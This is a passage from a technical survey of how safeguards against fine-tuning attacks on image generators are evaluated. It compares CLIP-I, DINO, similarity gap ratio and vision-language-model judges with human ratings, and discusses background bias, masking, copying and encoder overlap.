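The two columns rank the four methods in the same order. That is encouraging, but the study had only ten evaluators and did not report CLIP-I or DINO scores for the same faces, so it does not show how much better the identity score is than either of them.

An identity score also depends on a program detecting a face in the image. A safeguard may spoil some images so badly that the program detects none. If researchers leave those images out, the average covers only the attacker's best results and may make a rare breach look typical. If they give them a score of zero, they may report protection even though acquaintances would still recognise the person. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting the share of images without a detected face separately from the similarity of the rest.

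## Changes that move the scores while the concept stays the same

A similarity score can also change when the target concept has not. Suppose an attacker gets a perfect image of the toymaker's fox from a protected model, but the fox is sitting in snow, and in the reference photographs it is on a sofa. The toymaker would recognise the fox, but CLIP-I and the DINO score would probably both fall, and a researcher could mistake the lower scores for evidence that the protection worked.

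### How the background enters the score

CLIP and DINO give the whole picture one embedding, with no separate entries for the subject and its surroundings. A simplified model shows why this matters. Suppose that each embedding is the sum of a subject part and a background part at right angles to each other, and that the subject part accounts for a share $p$ of the squared length in both images. Their cosine similarity is then

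$$\cos(r,g)=p\,s+(1-p)\,b$$

where $s$ is the similarity of the two subjects and $b$ that of the two backgrounds. Let $p$ be 0.6. The right fox ($s=1$) in front of an unrelated background ($b=0$) scores 0.60. A different fox with $s=0.7$ on the original sofa ($b=1$) scores 0.82, so the wrong toy wins. Real embeddings do not divide this neatly, but they do combine both kinds of information in one direction.

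Besides the background, *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) lists colour palette, lighting, texture patterns, viewpoint and typical poses as influences on the scores. A match in any of these can raise CLIP-I and the DINO score even when the subject is reproduced no more faithfully.

*Finer-Personalization Rank* (Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP ViT-B/32 and DINOv2 to compare real photographs with one another, so a generator's mistakes cannot be the cause of low scores.

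| Real photographs of | CLIP similarity | DINOv2 similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Individual animals | 0.925 | 0.843 |
| Bird species | 0.837 | 0.726 |
| Car models | 0.782 | 0.434 |

Kilrain and colleagues attribute the low figures for cars to the more varied backgrounds in the car photographs. That is probably part of the reason, but two cars of the same model can also differ in colour, while two photographs of one zebra show the same stripes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the background. Even genuine photographs of the right car model can have a DINOv2 similarity of only 0.434, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the subject is wrong.

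### Pose, framing and other objects

A new pose changes which parts of the subject are visible. The fox's badge, for example, can't be seen from behind. The effect on the score probably depends on the kind of pose change, because CLIP was poor at telling left-facing from right-facing subjects in the MMVP-VLM benchmark. Mirroring the fox might barely change CLIP-I, while laying the fox on its back might change the score a good deal.

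An output can also match the reference image's pose because the generator relies too much on the reference. Duan and colleagues gave MS-Diffusion a photograph of a horse and prompted it for a robot horse in a neon city. As they increased the photograph's influence, the output copied more of the horse's pose and structure and followed the prompt less closely. The closer match in pose would raise a similarity score.

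Framing matters because it changes how much of the embedding the subject accounts for. If its share is $p$ in the reference image and $q$ in the generated one, the simplified model gives

$$\cos(r,g)=\sqrt{pq}\,s+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\,b$$

If the reference is a close-up of the fox with $p=0.8$ and the backgrounds are unrelated, a generated close-up of the same fox with $q=0.8$ scores 0.80. If the same fox is small in a wide landscape and $q=0.2$, the score is 0.40.

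Another object in the picture has a similar effect. If a teapot beside the fox reduces the fox's share from 0.6 to 0.3, the similarity to a reference with a share of 0.6 falls from 0.60 to 0.42. A second identical fox would add to the fox's share instead, so the score might stay the same or rise. These values come from the simplified model rather than an experiment, but they show why prompts for crowded scenes or distant views can lower a score even when the attack has succeeded.

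### Scoring the subject alone

The usual remedy is to isolate the subject before computing the embedding. *DreamCache* (2024), a method for personalised generation without fine-tuning, uses the segmentation program Grounded-SAM to outline the subject in the generated and reference images. *RealCustom++* (2024) uses a related program, SAM, for the same purpose.

*Decoupled Guidance* (2026), which presents a method for controlling subject and scene separately, reports scores for the same generators with and without this step. The test covers 39 subjects with 25 prompts each. The results below are for Stable Diffusion 2.1. P+, like Textual Inversion, trains only embeddings.

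| Method | CLIP-I | Masked CLIP-I | DINO | Masked DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 0.8086 | 0.8763 | 0.6256 | 0.7300 |
| P+ | 0.7828 | 0.8809 | 0.6052 | 0.7400 |
| DreamBooth | 0.8025 | 0.8862 | 0.6491 | 0.7792 |
| Decoupled Guidance | 0.7965 | 0.9000 | 0.6655 | 0.8019 |

Textual Inversion has the highest CLIP-I of the four methods on whole images and the lowest on masked ones. Its CLIP-T is also the lowest, at 0.273, which suggests that it reproduced more of the original surroundings and less of the scene in the prompt. CLIP and DINO rank the methods differently on whole images but identically on masked ones. There was an incentive to choose a measure that favours the paper's own method, but Textual Inversion also falls behind DreamBooth and P+ after masking, and that result doesn't depend on the new method.

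Masking changes the scale of the scores. If a program replaces every background with the same blank colour, $b$ becomes 1 in the simplified model and all the scores rise. The same drop in score then gives a smaller similarity gap ratio (SGR). Suppose a safeguard lowered DreamBooth's scores to those of CoRe, another fine-tuning method in the same comparison, which scored 0.531 on DINO and 0.662 on masked DINO. Both scores would fall by 0.118, but the SGR would be 18% on whole images and 15% on masked ones. The CLIP ratios would be 7.4% and 4.0%. A researcher who uses masked scores therefore has to measure the floor on masked images too.

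Masking removes the background but leaves differences in pose, viewpoint and lighting. It also depends on finding the subject correctly. *Decoupled Guidance* reports that Grounded SAM 2 produced unreliable outlines on a diffusion model's noisy intermediate images, which are very unlike the images Grounded SAM 2 was trained on. The speckled pictures that result from some safeguards could cause similar errors.

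Masking helps little when the target concept is an artistic style. Van Gogh's sky is as much in his style as the cypress in front of it, so masking out everything but the tree would discard part of that concept.

Kilrain and colleagues use a ranking instead of the similarity score itself. They compare each generated image with a gallery of real photographs, some of the right subject and some of very similar subjects, and check whether the right subject ranks first. If an unusual background lowers the similarity to every photograph about equally, the order stays the same. Their measure, mean average precision, is 1 when every photograph of the right subject ranks above all the others.

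The ranking still needs an encoder that can distinguish the subjects. For real photographs of individual animals, CLIP reached a precision of 0.485 despite its average similarity of 0.925. MiewID, an encoder trained to recognise individual animals, reached 0.803. For cars, the precision was 0.396 with CLIP, 0.228 with DINOv2 and 0.839 with an encoder trained on car models. Applying the method to the plush fox would require photographs of other plush foxes and preferably an encoder trained to tell such toys apart.

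### Copies of the training images

A generator that reproduces its training photographs matches their background, pose and framing, so it can outscore one that puts the same subject in a new scene, as the user wanted.

While developing EZIGen, Duan and colleagues tested a version that used features from the subject's photograph at every step of generation and largely pasted the subject into the output. Its DINO score was 0.762, close to the 0.774 that Ruiz and colleagues found for real photographs. The finished method lets the prompt determine the layout before it adds the subject's appearance. It follows prompts better, with a CLIP-T of 0.316 instead of 0.286, but its DINO score is lower, at 0.718.

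The effect was smaller in BLIP-Diffusion. Li and colleagues tested a version with a frozen text encoder and found that it copied its input images and neglected the prompts. CLIP-I rose from 0.773 to 0.782 and the DINO score from 0.566 to 0.568, while CLIP-T fell from 0.299 to 0.288. They rejected this version because users could no longer control it through text. Copying does not always raise image similarity by much, but in both papers the less useful generator scored higher on it.

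How closely a generator copies its subject also depends on how it is trained. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning was most likely to harm prompt-following when the subject's photographs lacked variety. In their paper on *DiffuseKronA*, a method for fine-tuning with few parameters, Marjit, Singh and colleagues (2024) report that training in overly large steps made images resemble the subject more but follow the prompt less.

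Copying can make a safeguard seem to work when the attacker can still generate the concept. Suppose the unprotected model memorises the photographs of the fox on the sofa, while the protected one learns the fox equally well but puts it in new scenes. In the simplified model with $p=0.6$, let the subject similarity be 0.9 in both cases and the background similarity 0.9 without the safeguard and 0.1 with it. The score is then 0.90 without the safeguard and 0.58 with it, which gives an SGR of 36%. The safeguard has stopped the model from copying the photographs, but the attacker can still produce the fox, and the pictures are more useful than before.

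CLIP-T can reveal some of this copying, and using separate test photographs can reduce the copying's effect on the similarity score. Kilrain and colleagues never show the generator the photographs in their gallery. They say earlier work used the same photographs to make and judge the images.

*Towards More Accurate Personalized Image Generation* (2025) also matches the test photographs to the prompts. It uses 20 subjects, each with five training images and ten test images. Each test image has ten captions that describe parts of the scene but leave out the subject. The generator produces ten images from each caption, or 1,000 per subject, and the program compares each one with the test image its caption describes. A copy of a training photograph therefore tends to have the wrong background, while an image that follows the prompt has roughly the right one. Masking remains useful because the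 background still affects the score, so a generic fox in the right meadow would also score higher.

### Which images serve as the reference

Li and colleagues, in their study of attacks on immunized models, use the same 100 Stable Diffusion v1.4 images per artist as references even when the attacker's training images come from a later generator, Stable Diffusion XL. Fixed references make different attacks easier to compare, but the score then measures how closely the output resembles Stable Diffusion v1.4's version of an artist such as Tyler Edlin, rather than the artist's own work.

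This choice suits a developer who wants to know whether an attacker can restore what the original model could do. It also fits Zheng and Yeh's aim for IMMA. For personal objects, however, the references are real photographs, so an SGR for a wooden pot and an SGR for a painter can support different claims.

Later work on style uses other references. The StyleGuard tests use images from a model trained on the unprotected originals, and Somepalli and colleagues use the artist's own works. A generator's own images would make bad references for an artist like Greg Rutkowski, whom Stable Diffusion 2.1 imitated poorly.

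Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a protected model on an illustrator's real drawings and obtains convincing imitations. If Stable Diffusion v1.4 could imitate her style only roughly, the attacker's images may differ considerably from its images and score low, which is false protection. An attack that restored only that rough imitation could score high, which is a false breach if her readers would not accept the images as hers.

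An experiment on image classifiers suggests that the difference between real and generated images can matter a great deal. Li and colleagues applied CONDNUM, an immunization method for classifiers, using either real photographs or images generated by FLUX.2, then tested both versions on real photographs.

| SGR (%) | Immunized on real photographs | Immunized on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 20.99 | 6.71 |
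| Flowers-102 | 5.61 | −4.98 |
| VMMRdb-196 (vehicles) | 35.58 | 6.45 |

Protection based on synthetic images transferred poorly to real ones. Style safeguards for generators might not share this weakness, but a test that uses generated images for the immunization, the attack and the references could not reveal it. Adding a set of the artist's real works, scored separately, would make the test more informative.

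### When the encoder also shaped the safeguard

A score is less trustworthy when the system under test was built with the same encoder. Suppose a developer trains a safeguard to push an attacker's images away from the reference images in CLIP's embedding space. Training tends to produce whatever change lowers the cosine similarity most easily, and people may not notice that change. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* shows how poorly an image's embedding can reflect its appearance. A low CLIP-I score would then show that the safeguard had met its training objective, but not that the fox was gone from the images.

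IMMA avoids the most direct form of this problem because its objective contains no CLIP or DINO similarity. But if a developer tries 20 settings and publishes the one with the lowest CLIP-I, part of the apparent protection may still come from chance or from peculiarities of CLIP. Another encoder might rank the settings differently.

Overlap between the models used in generation and evaluation does not always bias the result. EZIGen repeatedly refines an image and stops when its DINOv2 similarity to the previous version is high enough. Duan and colleagues then evaluate the result with DINO. The stopping rule compares successive outputs with each other rather than with the reference images, so it doesn't directly select for a high score. Always running ten rounds gave a DINO score of 0.720, slightly above the 0.718 with automatic stopping.

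A scoring model from the same family as the generator's encoder is only partly independent of it. BLIP-Diffusion uses CLIP ViT-L/14 to encode the subject and CLIP ViT-B/32 to score the output. *RealCustom++* reports CLIP-I with both sizes. If the two sizes agree, the result is less likely to depend on a quirk of one network, but both learned from the same images and captions and may share weaknesses.

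The specialised encoders that Kilrain and colleagues used offer a more independent check, because they are trained to tell similar subjects apart. A tester of safeguards could likewise reserve an encoder with different training data and a different objective, and keep it out of all training, tuning and selection. If CLIP-I fell sharply and the reserved encoder's score did not, the safeguard might have changed something that affects only CLIP's score. The reserved encoder might instead have missed a real change, so a person would have to look at the images where the two disagree.

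### When a shared bias cancels

Comparing the protected model with the unprotected one can remove some of these biases, because many of them affect both models. If both receive the same prompts and random seeds and the program compares both with the same references, a difficult background should lower both scores. Let $s_A$ be the subject similarity for the unprotected model and $s_I$ that for the protected one. If the background similarity $b$ and the subject's share $p$ are the same for both models, the difference between their scores is $p(s_A-s_I)$, which does not depend on $b$.

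It does not drop out of the SGR, which becomes

$$\text{SGR}=\frac{p\,(s_A-s_I)}{p\,s_A+(1-p)\,b}$$

With $p=0.6$, $s_A=0.9$ and $s_I=0.5$, the ratio is 39% if $b=0.2$ and 28% if $b=0.8$, so the same safeguard looks stronger when the backgrounds match the references less well. Two safeguards compared with the same unprotected model would rank in the same order whatever the value of $b$, provided neither changes the background.

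Matched comparisons also help because some subjects are much harder than others. Marjit and colleagues report an average DINO score of 0.661 for DreamBooth with low-rank adaptation on 42 sets of images, with a spread of 0.127. Their own method averaged 0.677. If the two methods had been tested on different subjects, the choice of subjects could easily have produced that difference of 0.016.

The bias no longer cancels if the safeguard changes the background, pose or framing. Using the same seed does not prevent this, because models with different weights can turn the same initial noise into different compositions. Copying is especially likely to bias the comparison, because a safeguard may reduce memorisation more than it reduces the ability to produce the subject. The bias also remains if the references favour one model's version of a style, or if the developer optimised only the protected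 model against the scoring encoder.

In their study of immunization, Li and colleagues apply each change in the attack to the unprotected model as well, and report how far each model's similarity moves. For one set of changes to the training settings, the unprotected model's average similarity changed by −0.024 to +0.002, while the immunized model's rose by 0.038 to 0.209. SGR therefore fell mainly because the immunized model's images got closer to the references, not because the unprotected model's got worse.

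That precaution does not show whether the immunized model came closer to the references in the target concept or in something incidental. For objects, a researcher could check by cutting out the subject and scoring only the background. If one model's backgrounds are clearly closer to the references than the other's, the whole-image SGR partly measures that difference.

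## Agreement with human raters in ordinary image generation

The weaknesses of CLIP-I and the DINO score would matter less if the scores usually agreed with human raters. The largest comparisons with human ratings come from ordinary image generation. Researchers ran generators such as DreamBooth without any safeguard, asked people to rate the images, and checked whether the scores agreed with the ratings.

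### How researchers measure agreement

Most of these studies use a correlation. For a rank correlation, researchers rank $n$ images by people's ratings and again by the metric. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of image $i$ and there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 when the two orders are the same, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Pearson's correlation, $r$, uses the ratings and scores instead of their ranks, and measures how closely they follow a straight line. Neither depends on the metric's scale, so a metric that drops from 0.81 to 0.80 while people's ratings drop from 9 to 1 can still correlate perfectly with them.

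Pairwise accuracy is easier to interpret. It is the share of image pairs in which the metric gives the higher score to the image people prefer, so random guessing gets about 50%.

Researchers can apply these measures to single images or to whole systems. For systems, they first average the ratings and the scores over all of a generator's images, then compare the averages. The two levels can give opposite results, as in this invented example with three generators and three images from each:

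| Generator | People's ratings | Metric's scores | Mean rating | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 7 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.40 | 4 | 0.50 |
| B | 2, 5, 8 | 0.51, 0.61, 0.41 | 5 | 0.51 |
| C | 3, 6, 9 | 0.52, 0.62, 0.42 | 6 | 0.52 |

The metric ranks the three generators exactly as people do, so its system-level correlation is 1. But within each generator, it gives the best image the lowest score and orders only one pair in three correctly, for a rank correlation of −0.5. Across all nine images, the correlation is −0.35. Something other than quality, such as the background, might change the scores of individual images while having the same average effect on every generator.

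People also disagree with one another, and researchers usually treat the correlation between raters as the ceiling for a metric. That is a useful yardstick but not a strict limit, because the mean of several ratings contains less individual error than one person's rating. Suppose that raters share an underlying opinion, make independent errors of equal size, and have a correlation of $c$ with one another. A perfect metric would then correlate with the mean of $k$ raters at

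$$\sqrt{\frac{kc}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

With three raters and $c=0.48$, this is 0.86. A metric that reaches 0.48 therefore matches a single rater but is still far from perfect.

Raters can also agree and be wrong. For example, strangers might all accept a likeness that the person's sister would reject. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026), a benchmark for pictures of people, argues that judging a likeness depends on knowing the person, so it accepts ratings only from the person in the picture and people who know them.

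### Ranking whole systems

In the DreamBooth user study, 68% of answers favoured DreamBooth over Textual Inversion for preserving the subject, 22% favoured Textual Inversion and 10% were undecided. For following the prompt, the figures were 81%, 12% and 7%. DreamBooth also had the higher average DINO, CLIP-I and CLIP-T scores reported by Ruiz and colleagues. But this is a single comparison of two systems, so a metric unrelated to human preference would still have a 50% chance of agreeing with the raters. And although most answers favoured DreamBooth, more than a fifth of those about the subject favoured the system with the lower average scores.

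In a larger comparison, Duan and colleagues asked evaluators which of seven generators best preserved the subject's identity. Ranking the generators by how often evaluators chose them gave nearly the same order as ranking them by DINO score, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. Only DreamBooth and MS-Diffusion switched places. DreamBooth had a DINO score of 0.672 and 11% of the choices, while MS-Diffusion had 0.671 and 15%. The researchers had a stake in the comparison, since their own method came first on both measures, but the other six generators show the same pattern.

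In *DreamBench++*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2024) collected 150 reference images of objects, animals, people and styles and wrote nine prompts for each. They trained seven annotators to rate how well each generated image preserved the subject or style, on a scale from 0 to 4. At least two annotators rated each image. The table shows the average ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. IP-Adapter and IP-Adapter-Plus feed the generator features from an encoded reference image instead of fine-tuning it on each subject. Emu2 is a large model that accepts both images and text.

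| System | People's rating | DINO | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter-Plus | 0.755 | 0.834 | 0.917 |
| DreamBooth with low-rank adaptation | 0.571 | 0.628 | 0.784 |
| IP-Adapter | 0.570 | 0.667 | 0.855 |
| BLIP-Diffusion | 0.513 | 0.649 | 0.823 |
| DreamBooth | 0.453 | 0.544 | 0.753 |
| Emu2 | 0.410 | 0.539 | 0.763 |
| Textual Inversion | 0.316 | 0.437 | 0.726 |

The rank correlation with human ratings is 0.89 for DINO and 0.86 for CLIP-I, so both scores separate strong systems from weak ones fairly well. They are less reliable for systems of similar quality. People rated DreamBooth with low-rank adaptation above BLIP-Diffusion, but its CLIP-I score is 0.039 lower. They rated the same DreamBooth system equal to IP-Adapter, but the two CLIP-I scores differ by 0.071.

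Rankings of only a few systems can mislead. *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested several metrics on ImagenHub, a benchmark with human ratings of generated images. LPIPS ranked four systems that generate images of a given subject in the same order as people did. But LPIPS is poorly suited to recognising a subject in a new position, and a random order of four systems would match the human ranking one time in 24. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rated individual images reasonably well, but its ranking of the four systems had a correlation of only 0.20 with the human ranking.

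### Rating single images

Three people rated each image in ImagenHub. They gave it 0, 0.5 or 1 for semantic consistency, meaning how well it matched the prompt and the reference subject, and a second rating for perceptual quality, meaning how natural and free of defects it looked. Ku and colleagues computed the rank correlation between these ratings and each metric separately for each generator. The table shows the results for semantic consistency. In the multi-concept test, each image had to contain two particular subjects.

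| Task and generator | DINO | CLIP-I | Between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subject: Textual Inversion | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| One subject: BLIP-Diffusion | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| One subject: DreamBooth | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| One subject: DreamBooth with low-rank adaptation | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Multi-concept: Custom Diffusion | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Multi-concept: DreamBooth | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
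| Multi-concept: Textual Inversion | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

For images of one subject, DINO averages 0.42 and CLIP-I 0.30, while the average between raters is 0.48. Ku and colleagues conclude that DINO is an effective metric for this task. It comes close to the agreement between two people, but reaches only about half of the 0.86 that a perfect metric could achieve under the assumptions above. Its agreement with raters also varies widely between generators. It does best on Textual Inversion, perhaps because that method often fails outright, which makes its good and bad images easier to tell apart.

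Raters agreed more about the multi-concept images than about images of one subject, so the multi-concept images are not inherently hard to judge. They are a problem for DINO and CLIP-I because each reference image shows only one of the subjects.

These correlations depend on more than likeness. Raters should mark down an image that copies the reference photograph and ignores the prompt, although its DINO score would probably be high. Even a metric that measured likeness perfectly could therefore have only a modest correlation with these ratings.

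DINO is a poor measure of perceptual quality. In nine of ten tests of generation and editing, its correlation with the quality ratings was between −0.27 and 0.08. In the tenth, DreamBooth with one subject, it was 0.35.

Peng and colleagues' ratings are a better test of likeness because annotators rated prompt-following separately. Within each system, the Pearson correlations with people were as follows:

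| System | DINO | CLIP-I | GPT-4o | Between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu2 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| DreamBooth | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Textual Inversion | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| DreamBooth with low-rank adaptation | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| BLIP-Diffusion | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| IP-Adapter | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| IP-Adapter-Plus | −0.04 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

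IP-Adapter-Plus ranked first among the seven systems by both DINO score and human judgment, but the DINO scores of its individual images were unrelated to people's ratings of them. These real data show the same pattern as the invented example.

The raters agreed at 0.60 about which IP-Adapter-Plus images were better, so the images still differed in quality enough for people to notice. People also gave IP-Adapter and DreamBooth with low-rank adaptation almost the same average rating, yet DINO's correlation with human ratings is 0.06 for one and 0.47 for the other. Peng and colleagues found that DINO scores are higher for images that keep the subject's overall shape, while texture and facial features have little effect. If a generator nearly always gets the shape right, its images may differ mostly in ways that barely change the DINO score.

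The three fine-tuning methods are the most relevant to safeguards, because an attacker adapts a model by fine-tuning it. For these methods, both scores reach a Pearson correlation of about 0.5 with people's ratings, which means that a straight-line prediction from either score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

In the ImagenHub results, DINO agrees with human ratings better than CLIP-I does for single subjects, while Peng and colleagues find that CLIP-I agrees slightly better on average. CLIP-I's correlation with human ratings is 61% of the correlation between raters, and DINO's is 51%. The two studies used different subjects, reference images and instructions, so the general preference for DINO that began with the DreamBooth paper is not firmly supported even for ordinary generators.

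CLIP-T agrees with human raters more closely on systems than on single images, and readers can mistake one kind of agreement for the other. Peng and colleagues describe it as strongly aligned with people on prompt-following, and its rank correlation with human ratings over the seven systems is 0.89. On single images the correlation ranges from 0.21 to 0.42, while the correlation between raters ranges from 0.45 to 0.64. The later benchmark *DSH-Bench* (2026) adopts CLIP-T on the grounds that *DreamBench++* had shown it to be highly consistent with human annotations. That is a fair reason to use CLIP-T to compare systems, but not to decide whether a particular image follows its prompt.

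### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model accepts images and text and answers in words. To use one as a judge, researchers give it the reference image, the generated image and written instructions, and ask for a rating. Unlike cosine similarity, this method lets researchers specify what matters. Peng and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise the task and plan the evaluation before rating, and to consider shape, colour, texture and, where relevant, facial features. Ku and colleagues asked for separate ratings of several requirements and used the lowest, so that a perfect background could not make up for the wrong subject.

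In both studies, GPT-4o's scores agreed with human ratings more closely than either similarity score did. On ImagenHub's single-subject images, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings of semantic consistency was 0.48, the same as the correlation between raters. The gap was largest on multi-concept images, where GPT-4o's correlation was 0.45 and DINO's was 0.10. In *DreamBench++*, GPT-4o reached 83% of the correlation between raters, and it was still useful for judging images from IP-Adapter-Plus, while the DINO score was not.

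The choice of model makes a large difference, however. On the single-subject images, GPT-4V reached 0.40 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.29, both below DINO, while the small open model LLaVA reached 0.03. Peng and colleagues also compared several 2024 models using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that accounts for the rating values and for chance agreement. An August version of GPT-4o reached 84% of the agreement between people, the May version 79%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 63%. Newer models may well do better, but researchers using one as a judge have to state the exact version, as they should for an encoder.

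Small changes to the instructions also affect the ratings. When Peng and colleagues removed the scoring criteria, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell by 0.09 to 0.23 for all seven systems. Asking it to explain its reasoning improved its ratings of prompt-following but worsened its ratings of the subject, possibly because the explanations included the background. Adding rated examples usually made the results worse. Ku and colleagues also found this, because the models confused the example images with the ones they were meant to rate.

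Several other faults would matter in a test of safeguards:

- GPT-4o's average rating for preserving the subject was higher than people's for all seven systems in *DreamBench++*. A fixed pass mark based on human ratings would therefore produce too many false breaches.
- The order of the images can change the verdict when GPT-4V or GPT-4o compares two outputs. Peng and colleagues avoided this by asking for a rating of each image separately.
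- The models in Ku and colleagues' tests sometimes treated an original and its edited version as identical, missing small changes in colour and texture. A missing badge on the fox could escape them too.
- GPT-4V refused to evaluate some images that resembled real people, and Ku and colleagues left those images out. In a test of a safeguard for faces, many of the successful attacks could be among the missing images.

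A later paper, *Mind-the-Glitch* (2025), examined small errors more closely. It generated 100 images with each of three recent systems and had people mark the regions where the subject differed from the reference. A vision-language model gave most of the images between 75 and 95 points, regardless of these differences. The paper's own metric, which matches corresponding parts of the two images, agreed better with the marked regions.

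*A Threshold-Free Visual-Semantic Matching Metric for Evaluating Consistency in Subject-Driven Image Generation* (2026) builds on this approach and finds the same crowding of scores with Gemini as the judge. On 80 held-out image pairs, the Pearson correlation with the reference scores was 0.014 for CLIP-I, 0.110 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for Gemini. The paper's own metric reached 0.634, and 0.438 on images from the three real generators, where people had marked the errors by hand. Both papers test for local inconsistencies rather than overall likeness, which favors their own metrics. But the low result for DINOv2 suggests that a newer encoder alone does not solve the problem of small details.

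*DSH-Bench* argues that GPT-4o was not optimised for judging whether an image preserves a subject, and instead trains a dedicated model on annotated examples. Such a model may learn what its annotators care about, but it would need to be tested again on subjects and errors missing from its training examples.

### A score that rises while ratings fall

A score can correlate moderately with human ratings and still miss a severe decline. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested image-editing models on pictures of China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. Each model edited a picture five times in a row, with an instruction to make it represent, for example, traditional food in Korea. Seventeen raters, each with close knowledge of one of the countries, rated image quality and cultural representation from 1 to 5. The human quality score is the average of these two ratings.

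The automatic measure was CLIPScore, which, like CLIP-T, compares an image with a text. Its correlation with the human quality score was 0.42. Over the five edits, however, CLIPScore rose by an average of 0.7% while the human quality score fell by more than 40%. For pictures of Nigeria, the Qwen model's CLIPScore rose by 5.1% while its human score fell by 66% to 1.14, close to the lowest possible rating. The deteriorating images apparently still showed enough of what the text named to match it.

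The study also tested Aesthetic Score, an automatic rating of visual appeal. Its correlation with human ratings was much higher, at 0.78, and it declined over the edits. But it declined less than the human ratings did, often staying between 3.0 and 3.5 when they fell to 1.

The paper's alternative metric uses a vision-language model to answer questions about the image, with background information from Wikipedia. According to the main text, the metric agreed with human raters on the best of four images 73.8% of the time and on the worst 83.7%. The detailed results by model and country average only about 48% and 67%. Guessing would give 25%, so the metric is informative, but the lower figures make a weaker case for using it in place of human raters.

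### Applying these results to safeguards

A test of a safeguard compares averages from a protected and an unprotected model, so the agreement on whole systems is the more relevant evidence. It gives some reason to trust a large drop in the DINO score when both models produce ordinary images, but much less reason to trust a small difference. CLIP-I differed by 0.071 between two systems that people rated the same, while IMMA lowered CLIP-I by only about 0.03 in Li and colleagues' Van Gogh test. The two experiments used different images and possibly different encoders, so 0.071 is not a general margin of error, but a difference of 0.03 is not convincing without human ratings.

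Agreement on single images matters when the attacker needs only one success. The average can hide a single accurate picture of the toymaker's fox. Somebody would have to pick it out from the other images, and a score with a correlation of 0.5 with human ratings could easily rank it below several generic foxes.

None of the correlations supports the similarity gap ratio (SGR) as a measure of how much protection a safeguard provides. The ratio depends on the size of a drop in similarity, while a correlation can be high even if the metric compresses large differences, as Aesthetic Score did. An SGR of 40% therefore doesn't mean that people would find 40% less of the target concept in the images.

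The images also differ. DreamBooth, IP-Adapter and the other systems in these studies were built to generate good images, and they typically fail by getting a detail wrong or neglecting the prompt. After an attack, a safeguarded model may produce speckled pictures, washed-out colours, distorted objects or pure noise. Such images would be rare among those rated in ImagenHub and *DreamBench++*, so a correlation computed from those ratings may not apply to them.

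DINO's weak correlation with perceptual quality was probably measured mostly on images with mild defects, and it could be quite different for images full of noise. The weak correlation therefore doesn't show that a low DINO score means the target concept is gone, because damage to the image might also lower the score. Researchers can find out whether the correlation changes only by showing people the images that attacked models produce, as the user studies of Glaze and IMMA did.

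## Human verdicts on attacks and defences

Shan and colleagues judged Glaze's protection with both CLIP and human raters, which allows a direct comparison. They fine-tuned two generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the weaker DALL·E-mega, to imitate 4 current and 195 historical artists, training each generator on the artists' original works and, separately, on copies that Glaze had altered.

### Genre shift and artists' ratings

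The human measure is the artist-rated protection success rate. Shan and colleagues showed participants, most of them professional artists, four original works by one artist and four imitations. Participants rated the protection's success on a five-point scale from "not successful at all" to "very successful". The success rate is the percentage who chose one of the top two answers. At least ten people judged each attempt, and the attempts covered 13 of the artists.

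The automatic measure, CLIP-based genre shift, is the share of imitations for which CLIP's top three genres do not include the artist's own. CLIP chooses from 40 genres, 27 historical and 13 digital. With $T_3(g_j)$ as its top three for imitation $g_j$ and $y$ as the true genre, the genre shift over $m$ imitations is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\big[\,y\notin T_3(g_j)\,\big]$$

A high value counts as successful protection.

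| Generator and artists | Artists' rating, no Glaze (%) | Genre shift, no Glaze (%) | Artists' rating, Glaze (%) | Genre shift, Glaze (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, current | 4.6 | 2.4 | 94.3 | 96.4 |
| Stable Diffusion, historical | 4.2 | 1.3 | 93.3 | 96.0 |
| DALL·E-mega, current | 31.9 | 6.4 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| DALL·E-mega, historical | 29.8 | 5.8 | 96.8 | 97.1 |

For Stable Diffusion, the two measures differ by at most three points. But these cases have either no protection or nearly complete protection, so we can infer little from their agreement about how genre shift would rank two safeguards that each work half the time.

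About 30% of artists rated Glaze as successful against DALL·E-mega even when it had not been applied. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the generator's lower image quality, which genre shift does not reflect. They had already warned that genre shift could only supplement the artists' ratings, because an imitation also fails when its quality is very low, "something that CLIP cannot measure".

The poor quality of DALL·E-mega's imitations had little effect on genre shift, as CLIP could place them almost as easily as real art. CLIP's top three genres missed the correct one for about 6% of the imitations, compared with 3.6% of genuine works from WikiArt and 5.8% of genuine digital works from the website ArtStation.

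This insensitivity can make a defence look more effective than it is. For current artists imitated with DALL·E-mega, Glaze raised the protection success rate by 65.5 points when artists rated the results, but by 91 points when it was measured by genre shift. Artists judged that nearly a third of the attempts had failed even without Glaze because of the generator, and the genre-shift increase wrongly includes most of those failures in Glaze's effect.

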